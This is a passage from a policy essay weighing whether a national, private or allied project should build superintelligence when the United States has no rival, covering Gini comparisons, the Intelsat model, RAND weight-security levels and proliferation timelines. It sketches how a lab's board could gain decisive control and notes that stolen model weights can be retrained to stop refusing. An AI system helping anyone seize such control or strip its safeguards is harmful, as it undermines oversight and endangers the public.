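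The 59 percent describes only one country. In a reply, Wohlforth (2012) called it a convoluted way of saying "Iraq and Afghanistan". He pointed out that by most other measures, such as a person's chance of dying in organised violence, the same years were the most peaceful since the modern system of states began. In the last column of the table, unipolarity looks a little calmer than a world of several great powers and much less calm than a world of two, but four wars are too few to settle the matter.

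Wohlforth conceded that his original argument was incomplete, because peace among the major powers also requires the leading state to choose to stay involved. The two men's findings are compatible, since people in general may be safer under one great power even though weak states that defy it are in more danger.

Superintelligence could leave many more states unable to deter an American attack. Monteiro counts Russia, Pakistan and even North Korea as major powers because their nuclear weapons can deter one. If a superintelligent system could find every submarine and shoot down every missile, those countries would become as exposed as Iraq was. Their governments would also expect this, which would give them a reason to threaten war or steal the technology before they lost their deterrent.

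Monteiro's theory stops applying if the leading state can control how every other state behaves abroad, because such a world is a hierarchy in which states no longer balance against each other. The theory therefore helps explain the dangerous period before complete dominance, but not what would follow.

Who owns the project affects how frightened other governments are. They have more reason to fear a laboratory under military command than a company that sells the same system to their hospitals. But the company offers only limited reassurance, because its home government can seize its systems or ban their export. Bostrom accepts that Washington might ban exports even under his own plan for open global investment.

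### From laboratory to world government

Forethought's short research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how complete dominance might come about. Somebody has to decide whose instructions an AGI ultimately obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If the AGI then rapidly improves itself into superintelligence, the board could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. It could build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to do so.

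This would happen only if progress were fast, lasted a long time and depended little on outsiders. If progress were slower, competitors would catch up. Forethought thinks nobody can yet rule out fast progress.

A company is the least likely developer to become a world government, because its own government starts out much stronger and can watch it and seize it. A national project has no comparable authority above it. Other countries would have to restrain it by threatening war or withholding parts for making chips, and threats of war are much weaker if none of those countries is a great power.

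Forethought still concludes that the possibility of world government is a reason for governments to lead the project, preferably several democracies together. Company boards and shareholder votes were not designed to control political power, and a chief executive whom the AI obeyed could ignore them. Democracy has a better record of controlling political power than any other system people have tried.

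That is a good argument about who should rule the world if somebody must, but a person who mainly wants to prevent anyone from ruling it could use Forethought's reasoning to prefer a company. Forethought answers that the government would take over a successful company anyway, in a hurry and without involving other countries. This is plausible if officials notice in time. Forethought holds these conclusions weakly and says they leave out many other considerations.

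### The other 95.8 percent

Bostrom objects to an American national project partly because it would exclude so many people. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so the other 95.8 percent would have no ownership and no vote. He uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to compare this with a company whose shares anyone can buy. The coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and almost 1 when one person has everything.

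To calculate it, line up all the people in the world from those with the least control to those with the most. Then draw a curve showing what share of the total belongs to the first 10 percent, the first 20 percent and so on. If B is the area under the curve, the Gini coefficient is

**G = 1 − 2B**

Bostrom assumes that every American has an equal say in the national project and no foreigner has any. The curve then stays at zero for the first 95.8 percent of people and rises in a straight line to 1 over the last 4.2 percent. The area under it is a thin triangle:

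**B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021**

**G = 1 − 2 × 0.021 = 0.958**

He estimates between 0.90 and 0.92 for global share ownership. He starts from a published figure of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it because shares are more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of Americans, for example, own about 35 percent of the country's wealth but 54 percent of its listed shares. By this measure, a company owned by the world's investors would have slightly less unequal ownership than a project owned by all Americans.

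The estimate is sensitive to how many people own shares and how unequally those shares are divided. If a fraction x of the world's people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − x(1 − g). If a fifth of humanity owns shares and g is 0.8, the coefficient for everyone is 0.96, which eliminates the company's advantage.

Votes can also be distributed much less equally than shares. If a handful of founders held half the votes, as Bostrom's share classes would allow, everybody else's part of the Lorenz curve would be half as high. An area under the curve of 0.045 would fall to 0.0225, raising the Gini coefficient from 0.91 to 0.955.

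| Who has control | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| One person | almost 1 |
| All Americans equally | 0.958 |
| A few founders with half the votes, the world's shareholders with the rest | 0.955 |
| The world's shareholders, in proportion to their shares | 0.90–0.92 |
| Everyone in the world equally | 0 |

Even ordinary shareholders often don't cast their own votes. Three investment firms, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes in the largest American companies on behalf of people who invest in their funds. Bostrom likens these firms to elected representatives. Savers can move their money, but fund managers don't campaign on what they would do with superintelligence.

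The American figure is also too favourable, because Americans would not all have an equal say. The nearest existing case is nuclear weapons. Gibbons notes that the president alone can order their use, while some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. If control of superintelligence worked the same way, the national project would belong in the top row of the table.

More seriously, the Gini coefficient makes the difference between dictatorship and democracy look small. Moving from one ruler to 340 million equal citizens lowers it by only 0.042. Moving from those citizens to the world's shareholders lowers it by about 0.05, which makes the second change look like the larger improvement. Forethought instead counts the people represented. Going from one person to a hundred million multiplies that number by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to everyone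 on Earth multiplies it by only about ten. Most people who fear a dictator would probably prefer that measure.

Share ownership is a reasonable guide to who would receive the company's profits. Bostrom's case about profits is stronger than his figures suggest, because foreign governments would tax their residents' dividends and could spend the revenue on people who own no shares. But share ownership is a poor guide to influence, because a foreign shareholder would have a vote in the company but not in American elections, and the American government could forbid the company to release a system or train the next one.

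### When only America had the bomb

The closest precedent for one country controlling a decisive technology is the period from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put nuclear materials and plants under government control and stopped the United States from sharing what it knew with other countries, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb.

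Two months before the Act became law, the United States offered to give up its monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the country at the United Nations, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from uranium mines to reactors. Its inspectors would be able to go anywhere, and no permanent member of the Security Council would be able to use its veto to protect a country that cheated. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

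The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy the weapons and then work out the controls, and he refused to give up the veto. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would not disarm in exchange for a promise, and they tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the plan.

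The Baruch Plan might have failed in any form, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Spies inside the Manhattan Project helped the Soviets build one by 1949.

The American government had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and did not try to rule the world, which is mildly reassuring. But it had few bombs, perhaps 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin that year, the United States flew in food and coal. Monteiro does not count these years as unipolar, because Soviet strength on land balanced American power. The United States behaved this way when a rival could hurt it, and a sole great power would not be in that situation.

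Superintelligence also differs from nuclear bombs because it could help design its own successors. The American nuclear lead began to shrink as soon as other countries started building their own bombs, but a superintelligent system might increase its owner's lead every month. A growing lead would make it easier to dominate other countries and reduce the motive to share the technology. Baruch made his offer when most officials expected the American monopoly to end eventually. Without the Soviet Union, nobody could have vetoed his plan, but the United States would have had less reason to propose it.

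### Bringing allies in

Aschenbrenner's national project would include other countries in two tiers. In the inner tier, close democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help build superintelligence. The outer tier would be open to many more countries, including some dictatorships. Its members would agree not to build their own superintelligence, and in return they would share the peaceful benefits and get a promise that nobody would use it to attack them.

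Aschenbrenner compares the inner tier to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their work on the bomb and not to use it without each other's consent. The agreement is an unfortunate model because the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off within a year of the end of the war. Many members of Congress who voted for the act did not know the agreement existed. Britain had to develop its own bomb, which it tested in 1952. An ally that joins early therefore needs a firmer commitment than a leader's promise.

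*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares a private project, a national project and one that the United States runs with allies and companies. It ranks them on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids hostile competition | 2 | 3 | 1 |
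| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield says AI governance researchers disagree about them. If every quality mattered equally, the private and national projects would tie, and the allied project would be well ahead of both. Without a rival able to race, hostile competition matters less, which helps the national project. But misuse matters more because nobody outside can resist it, and that hurts the national project most.

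Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, offers the most developed model for an allied project. Intelsat was the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States and a small group of allies founded it in 1964, two years after Congress voted for a global system, and its network covered the world by 1969.

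The United States began with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes, and the first agreement kept its share from falling below 50.5 percent. But important decisions needed another 12.5 percentage points from the other members, which meant winning over at least some Europeans. If members still disagreed after 60 days, 8.5 points were enough to decide budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many. So the United States could block anything but could not make the biggest decisions alone. A new agreement in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent.

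The allies had not forced any of this on the United States, which had the technology and money to build the network alone. American officials wanted to win over developing countries before the Soviet Union did. They also wanted to stop the telephone company AT&T from first building a private system, which they expected would serve only rich countries, where most of the calls were. Poor countries might similarly complain that private AI companies would serve only rich ones.

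Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will sometimes share control voluntarily, but the United States did so mainly to compete with a rival. When the Cold War ended, the United States had less reason to care about the consortium. Commercial competitors were also taking its business, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### Counting the votes

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty based on the Intelsat model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that kept the rules, and later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent.

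If governments held all these shares on behalf of their citizens, and the shares outside the nine founders were spread evenly by population, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.6, far lower than for a national project or a company. But with 52 percent, the United States would win every ordinary vote even if every other country opposed it. In those votes, the other members would have about as much power as foreigners have in a national project. Krauthammer called this "pseudo-multilateralism", in which a dominant state acts alone and collects partners for appearances.

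Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These decisions include which laboratory does the work, when to release a model and what limits to put on the instructions it obeys. The nine founders together have 67 percent of the votes, just enough to reach two-thirds.

A weakness in the draft treaty could give the United States two-thirds of the vote on its own. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent, and the treaty counted only voting shares, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 percent. The only real check would then be the founders' consent, which is in the summary of the proposal but not in the draft treaty's voting rule.

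Timing is a harder problem because the treaty would be temporary, with a permanent one to follow by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever came first. Temporary terms suited the Europeans in 1964 because everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the Europeans could hope for a better deal later. If the American lead in AI were growing, waiting would weaken the allies' position. Without a rival to turn to, they would need to get the terms they wanted at the start.

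The proposal tentatively favours an international project over well-regulated companies, mainly because such a project would allow pauses and keep any one country from controlling superintelligence. Its author has since become more doubtful, and now thinks it more likely that AI will improve less explosively and that ordinary commercial incentives will make it safe.

### Limits that nobody can force

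The political scientist Ikenberry, in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, offers a general reason for a dominant state to restrain itself. He argues that American alliances survived the end of the Soviet threat because their institutions bind all members, including the strongest. Weaker states fear that the leader will dominate or abandon them. If it accepts rules that make both harder, they cooperate willingly, which takes the leader less effort than coercing them. The rules can also protect its interests after its power fades.

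The National Interest's *Pushing Restraint*, a review of Ikenberry's later work, grants that the winners of great wars made new use of such institutions but questions how much this explains. The rules also failed to restrain the United States in 2003, when it invaded Iraq without the Security Council's approval and no other state could stop it.

Both of Ikenberry's reasons are weaker for a state with superintelligence. It might not need anyone's willing cooperation if machines could do the work and enforce its orders. It would also have little reason to insure itself against decline if it expected to remain dominant permanently.

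Until it has superintelligence, however, the United States needs other countries to supply advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. Belfield thinks this gives allies some leverage, but doubts that Asian allies would use it, because they rely on the United States to defend them against China. If China were not a great power, they would need that protection less and could use their leverage more easily, but they could not threaten to supply China instead, an option Forethought mentions. The leverage would last only until the United States could make everything itself, so allies would have to ask for a share of control before then.

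Americans might also want foreign limits for their own protection. Neither party knows who will be president when superintelligence arrives, and each has reason to fear the other's choice. If every leader had a 10 percent chance of wanting to be a dictator, and the chances were unrelated, the chance that a majority of nine leaders wanted it would be less than 0.1 percent. But the chances are related, because authoritarian movements spread between countries, and this protection applies only to decisions that the allies can block. Still, this motive doesn't depend on a rival or on allied strength, and it is probably the best reason for a dominant state to share control.

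The limits would have to be physical as well as legal, since a president who wanted to be a dictator would ignore a treaty. Forethought suggests putting half of the project's computing power in other member countries, splitting the encrypted model weights among the founders, and giving each founder access to switches that shut down the data centres. It admits that the United States might not accept the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. The United States could then continue with the rest, but it would lose part of its computing power and could not hide the break with the other founders from its own citizens.

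## When weaker states can still steal or build a dangerous system

An agreement with allies doesn't restrain a government that refuses to join it. If the United States has no rival great power, but North Korea, Iran and a few other states could each get a dangerous AI system within several years, its lead is fragile and it can't wait as long as it likes. Aschenbrenner thought only a government project could keep the technology from spreading.

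Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or groups, by theft, publication or independent work. The government has to guard American developers against theft, so it might matter who owns them. But taking over those developers would not stop North Korea from training its own model.

### How secure the weights would have to be

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing a password to bribing an employee or sending soldiers into the data centre. Attackers have already used most of them on real systems. The report also defines five security levels, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the last.

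| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
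| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

A capable state can collect software flaws that nobody else knows about and use several in one operation. It can get an agent hired, tamper with equipment before delivery, or pick up the faint signals that computers give off. Each additional attack costs it little because it has already paid for the tools. RAND found eight methods that are probably beyond criminals but within reach of leading state hackers. A company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against these methods.

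The weights of a leading model are enormous, which gives defenders an advantage. If they take up 2 terabytes, a thief who can send out 100 megabytes a second needs less than six hours to copy them. If the hardware allows only 1 megabyte a second, the theft takes 23 days, and somebody may notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits on transfer speed were extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would get in the way of legitimate users.

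Without China, the United States might not need SL5, although Russia also has very good hackers. SL3 would almost certainly be too low. North Korea reportedly spends between $400 million and $800 million a year on cyber operations, and the FBI blamed it for the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026. Protecting weights from North Korea probably takes at least SL4.

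### Whether only a government can provide it

In 2024 RAND thought that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Aschenbrenner goes further and wants the government to run the project. But the government can help a company without running it, as it does when it vets a defence contractor's staff.

Since then, researchers have tried to make SL5, the highest security level, available to more organisations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 study, proposes a national programme to develop SL5 for the government and private industry. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centres. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a building for running finished models that could reach SL5 with existing technology. The building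 would not protect the earlier research and training.

In their Forethought analysis, Hadshar and Davidson accept that a single project would probably have stronger security than several, because it would have more money, closer ties to the government and fewer separate systems to defend. But they see no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies, or require them to meet very high standards. They also expect a single project to attract more serious attacks, and sooner. If it grew large enough, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies would.

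One objection to having several companies build superintelligence is that a thief needs to rob only one. Suppose each of five companies has an independent 2 percent chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 percent. To bring that down to 2 percent, each company would have to reduce its own risk to about 0.4 percent. But if merging the companies into one project attracted more determined attacks and raised that project's risk to 10 percent, merging would not reduce the chance of theft.

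Hadshar and Davidson think centralising is more likely to reduce proliferation in general than to stop Chinese theft. They argue that better security keeps out weaker thieves first, while China has the skill to get past much of it and would try harder to rob a single national project. If China is not a rival, the likely thieves are those a single project would be best at keeping out. But they are also the ones several companies could most easily keep out if the law required them to try.

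Companies would not secure their systems well enough voluntarily. The higher security levels make research slower and less convenient, so a company that adopted them alone would fall behind its competitors. A law that applied to every company would remove that disadvantage. It would still slow the whole country down, but without a rival to race against, that is a minor objection rather than a serious one.

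The conflict between security and sales is harder to resolve. Patel's case for private development depends on companies selling their best systems to everybody, and RAND's 2024 study assumed that customers would need to reach those systems over the internet. At SL5 the weights sit on an isolated network, except when the system is in public use, and RAND thought protecting systems in use needed more research. The data centre in its 2026 design would have limited connections and fixed software, so RAND recommends it for national security and emergency services. A government project that wanted to sell civilian products would have the same difficulty. Whoever owns superintelligence, the public can safely have less access to it if states can steal it more easily.

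Methods may be even harder to keep secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that researchers carry them in their heads and can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A government could require security clearances and restrict what researchers publish, by contract or by law, but hundreds of people in a national project would also know the methods.

### Which has the better record

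In October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral said its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that the agents exploited flaws in business software Anthropic used and reached meeting transcripts, salary details and internal messages. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day.

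The agents did not reach any model weights or the code of Anthropic's AI systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). But some of the messages were about advanced models, and even a few messages can reveal a useful research idea. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's findings at a newspaper's request, thought that the problem was difficult but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Cathedral sells security software to the government, so it had a commercial reason to make the break-in sound alarming, while Anthropic had a reason to play it down.

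Whole models have leaked from AI companies. RAND counts at least one, and perhaps two, permanent leaks of models that were among the best available at the time. In the better-known case, Meta gave researchers access to its Llama model in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online.

The US government has lost dangerous secrets. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency. North Korean hackers then used one of those tools in WannaCry, an attack that infected about 200,000 computers in 150 countries. In 2015 the government admitted that hackers had stolen the background-check records of more than 21 million people.

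The US government's classified networks still had weaknesses in 2026. Intelligence agencies tested them with Anthropic's Mythos model, which found vulnerabilities within hours, an official told the Associated Press (KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). Senator Mark Warner said the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems", but the official said that finding the flaws did not mean the model could exploit them that quickly.

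The comparison is unfair to the government, because the best hackers in the world have been attacking it for decades. AI companies are newer targets, and they might never discover that their weights had been stolen. Still, the record gives little reason to expect that government ownership would make a laboratory secure. The stronger argument for public command is that officials could impose SL4 or SL5 without negotiating and keep the laboratory closed until it complied, though a law could give a regulator the same power over companies.

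### How long independent work would take

A state with few chips can eventually build what the leader built with many, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. The weaker state can also buy more chips.

Suppose the leader has G times as much computing power as the weaker state when it first builds the system. Each year, better methods cut the computing needed to build the system by a factor of a, and the weaker state's computing power grows by a factor of g.

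After t years the state has gᵗ/G times as much computing as the leader used, and it needs only 1/aᵗ times as much. It can build the system when the two are equal, which happens when (ag)ᵗ = G. The lag in years is therefore

**L = ln G / ln(a × g)**

The formula leaves out the leader's own growth because L measures how long the weaker state needs to reach one particular system. By then the leader may have a much better one, but the older system is still dangerous if it can design a pathogen.

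Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. New capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If a state has 1 percent of the world's computing power, its capacity grows as fast as everyone else's, and efficiency triples each year, then G is 72 and the lag is ln 72 / ln 7.5, or 2.1 years.

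The last two columns below show how much longer the lag would be if export controls stopped the state from getting any more chips, and if secrecy also reduced its yearly efficiency gain from 3 to 2.

| State's share of world computing | G | Lag if its computing grows 2.5 times a year | Lag if it gets no more chips | Lag if it also gains only 2 times a year in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.2 | 1.0 years | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
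| 1% | 72 | 2.1 years | 3.9 years | 6.2 years |
| 0.1% | 720 | 3.3 years | 6.0 years | 9.5 years |

Having a tenth as many chips adds only about 14 months to the lag in the third column, so a huge advantage in computing gives a government less time than it seems to. A government that wants more time has to slow the growth of the weaker state's computing power or the spread of methods.

The lag also limits how long the leader can wait. If the leader can build superintelligence but holds back for two years, a state with a lag of 2.1 years will be almost ready to build it when the wait ends. The five-year wait that looked best in the earlier illustration would need a lag close to the 6.2 years in the last column. Pausing research might also lengthen the lag, because weaker states get many of their methods from the leader.

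These figures are probably too high. With 10 percent of the world's computing power, China should be about a year behind by this formula, but its best open-weight model is only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. American chips are divided among several companies, so no single developer has 72 percent. Chinese developers may also train their models on the answers of American ones, and a smaller state could do the same. RAND lists this technique, called distillation, as an attack.

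### When a state can just download it

A state that is content to be slightly behind may be able to use an open-weight model instead of building its own. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models at cybersecurity tasks. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Earlier that year, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for two older Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (AISI, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

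Small groups can use open-weight models too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the best systems within a year.

Without Chinese developers, the lag might be longer, since the best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one. Washington could lengthen it further, without a national project, by passing a law that forbids American companies to publish the weights of dangerous models. A government laboratory would add to the problem if it published its weights, as Switzerland does with Apertus.

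### Chips, inspectors and treaties

The best-known plan for keeping dangerous AI from weaker actors is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. Much of the paper is about how great powers might deter one another, but its section on non-proliferation is mainly about terrorists and rogue states, so most of that section would still apply in a world with one great power.

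*Superintelligence Strategy* compares advanced AI chips to the uranium and plutonium in nuclear weapons. Under its proposal, officials would track every chip's location, license exports and resales, and check that buyers still had the chips they bought. Chips could carry software that reported their location and disabled them outside approved places. Developers would protect their model weights from theft, train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of users seeking help with sensitive biology. The refusals and identity checks fail once someone steals the weights, because the thief can train the model to stop refusing and run it without the checks.

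None of this requires the government to own an AI developer. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022 without owning Nvidia, which designs most of them. It needs help from the Netherlands and Taiwan, since American law alone can't control every chipmaking machine and factory. In the example above, stopping a state with 1 percent of the world's computing power from getting more chips adds 1.8 years to the lag. That extra time could be very useful, but smuggling would shorten it, and the state would keep the chips it already had.

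Inspectors can look for the large data centres that a state needs to train an advanced model, which use a lot of electricity and give off heat. This gets harder every year as training methods improve and require fewer chips. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips now and methods improve threefold each year, it would take about 11,000 chips in two years and about 400 in five. A government could hide 400 chips in an office building. Inspection works best while training still requires many chips, so a leader that waits has to use that time to build something else, such as better defences.

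Weaker states will also ask to inspect American facilities. Who owns the facilities makes some difference, because a military laboratory is harder to open to foreigners than a company's data centre. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, doesn't require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to let inspectors into their weapons plants, and other countries have resented the unequal terms ever since.

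The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they give up the bomb. An AI treaty could offer medicines and cheap access to safe models. The United States could sign it whether the developer was public or private, as long as the law let officials buy or require the promised services. A promise not to attack would be more difficult, because a weak state that gives up its programme has to trust a country that no other state can restrain. That trust would be harder to win if the military commanded a national project.

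### Sabotage and force

If a state refuses every offer, the leader may try to destroy its programme. Around 2010, Stuxnet, a computer virus reportedly made by the United States and Israel, damaged roughly a thousand machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, even though the plant was not connected to the internet. Iran replaced the machines and carried on, so the attack caused a limited delay.

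The armed forces and intelligence agencies that would carry out such attacks on data centres don't need to own the company that makes their software. A company might refuse to help, as Anthropic refused two uses of Claude, but in that dispute the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. The argument for direct command is stronger if only one company has a system that can find hidden programmes. Even then, Congress could require the company by law to help with specified missions, which would give the president much less power than command of the whole project.

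The greater difficulty is knowing whom to attack. Suppose that 10 of 100 suspected states and groups are building a dangerous system, and that intelligence agencies identify nine of them but also wrongly accuse nine of the 90 innocent ones. Half of the accused would be innocent, even though the agencies judged 90 percent of each group correctly. Real agencies might do worse, because an AI programme is easier to hide than a uranium plant.

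A great power with superintelligence might be able to spy on other states much more effectively and disable a data centre without killing anyone. That would make force more accurate, but also more tempting. A president could also stop any foreign project, including a safe one, and justify this as non-proliferation.

### Vaccines and software repair

Defences reduce the harm a weaker state can do with a dangerous system, so they help even when theft prevention and inspection have failed. Governments can pay for stocks of protective masks, systems that detect new diseases in sewage, and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. They can also use AI to find and fix software flaws before an attacker finds them. Private companies can do almost all of this work under contract.

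Whether defence can keep up depends partly on time. Defenders who get the best closed models on release day have six or seven months before anyone can download a model as good at hacking. That may be enough to repair important programs, but developing a vaccine takes longer. In 2020 the first Covid vaccine reached the public about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, a record time. A pathogen made with AI could spread around the world in a few weeks.

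Fixes to open-source software can help attackers, because they show where the flaw was and are often public before most users have installed them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six versions, at about $1,000 each. Defenders can deliver updates faster, but hospitals and factories may be unable to restart their machines whenever an update arrives.

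Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is too late to keep such hacking abilities away from attackers, so organisations have to prepare. The vulnerabilities that came to light in October 2026 showed how much work preparing takes. But in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are joining the effort to repair the internet.

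Wide access also helps defenders, a point in favour of private development. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic complied by disabling both models for everyone. More than 100 security experts and executives objected, writing that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away hurt defenders while adversaries were advancing rapidly.

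The experts' argument is much weaker for biology. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of machines in a day, but nobody can update human bodies that way. If superintelligence makes it easy to design pathogens, wide access could help attackers much more than defenders, and the sensible policy would be to keep that ability away from nearly everyone.

### What American dominance did about the bomb

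From 1991 to 2006 the United States was the only great power and tried to stop weaker states from getting nuclear weapons. It had some important successes. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, and Libya abandoned its programme in 2003. But Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998 and North Korea tested its first in 2006, a year after Aschenbrenner's date for the height of American hegemony.

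Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme began with a theft. In the 1970s the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that supplied Urenco, a European uranium business. He took home to Pakistan designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the names of companies that made the parts. Pakistan still needed about ten years before it could build a bomb. Someone who steals model weights can skip most of that time, because computers that can run them may already be available.

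From the late 1980s, Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. American and British agencies watched it for several years before they acted, and in October 2003 the authorities seized a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan had stolen the designs from a private company's files, but he ran a Pakistani government laboratory for most of the time he was selling them, and public ownership did not stop him from selling the laboratory's secrets.

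In Iraq, the United States used force against a weapons programme that no longer existed. After the 1991 war, UN inspectors found and destroyed nuclear facilities that American bombs had missed. Inspectors returned in late 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded two weeks later. Its own investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. About 4,500 American troops and more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war.

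North Korea was much closer to a bomb, but the United States did not attack it. The Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon in 1994, when North Korean artillery could have killed a great many people in Seoul. Instead it made a deal that froze the reactor for eight years, much longer than the delay that Stuxnet later caused in Iran. Meanwhile, North Korea got centrifuge technology from Khan, which gave it a second route to the bomb. The deal collapsed in 2002, and the following year North Korea's government said the invasion of Iraq showed that a country needed a powerful deterrent.

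Later events made such deals harder to offer. NATO helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 despite promising in 1994 to respect its borders. A government considering whether to give up a dangerous AI system would know what happened to Libya and Ukraine.

Preventing the spread of dangerous AI may be harder than this record suggests. Unlike enriched uranium, an AI model can be copied, and the computing power needed to train one to a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. But the record is still relevant to ownership. The American government owned all its own nuclear weapons throughout these years, and this did not stop Pakistan or North Korea from building theirs. Inspectors, trade controls, bargaining and intelligence had more effect, and a government can use all of them without owning the industry.

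### How the best arrangement changes

The case for government command is strongest when theft is easy and attackers are ahead of defenders. One stolen copy could then do irreparable harm, so confining development to a few heavily guarded sites may be worth the danger of concentrated power. But the government should command the companies only if a law that applies to all of them can't make them secure enough.

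If weaker states could build a dangerous system soon after the leader does, the leader has reason to prepare defences quickly. This doesn't justify nationalising American laboratories, because a state that can build its own system doesn't need to steal one. If weaker states would need much longer to build a system, the leader gains time only if theft is hard, because a state that steals one doesn't have to wait until it can build its own.

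In the table, a lag is long if it gives the leader enough time to do the safety work it wants, and theft is hard if weaker states would probably fail to get the weights.

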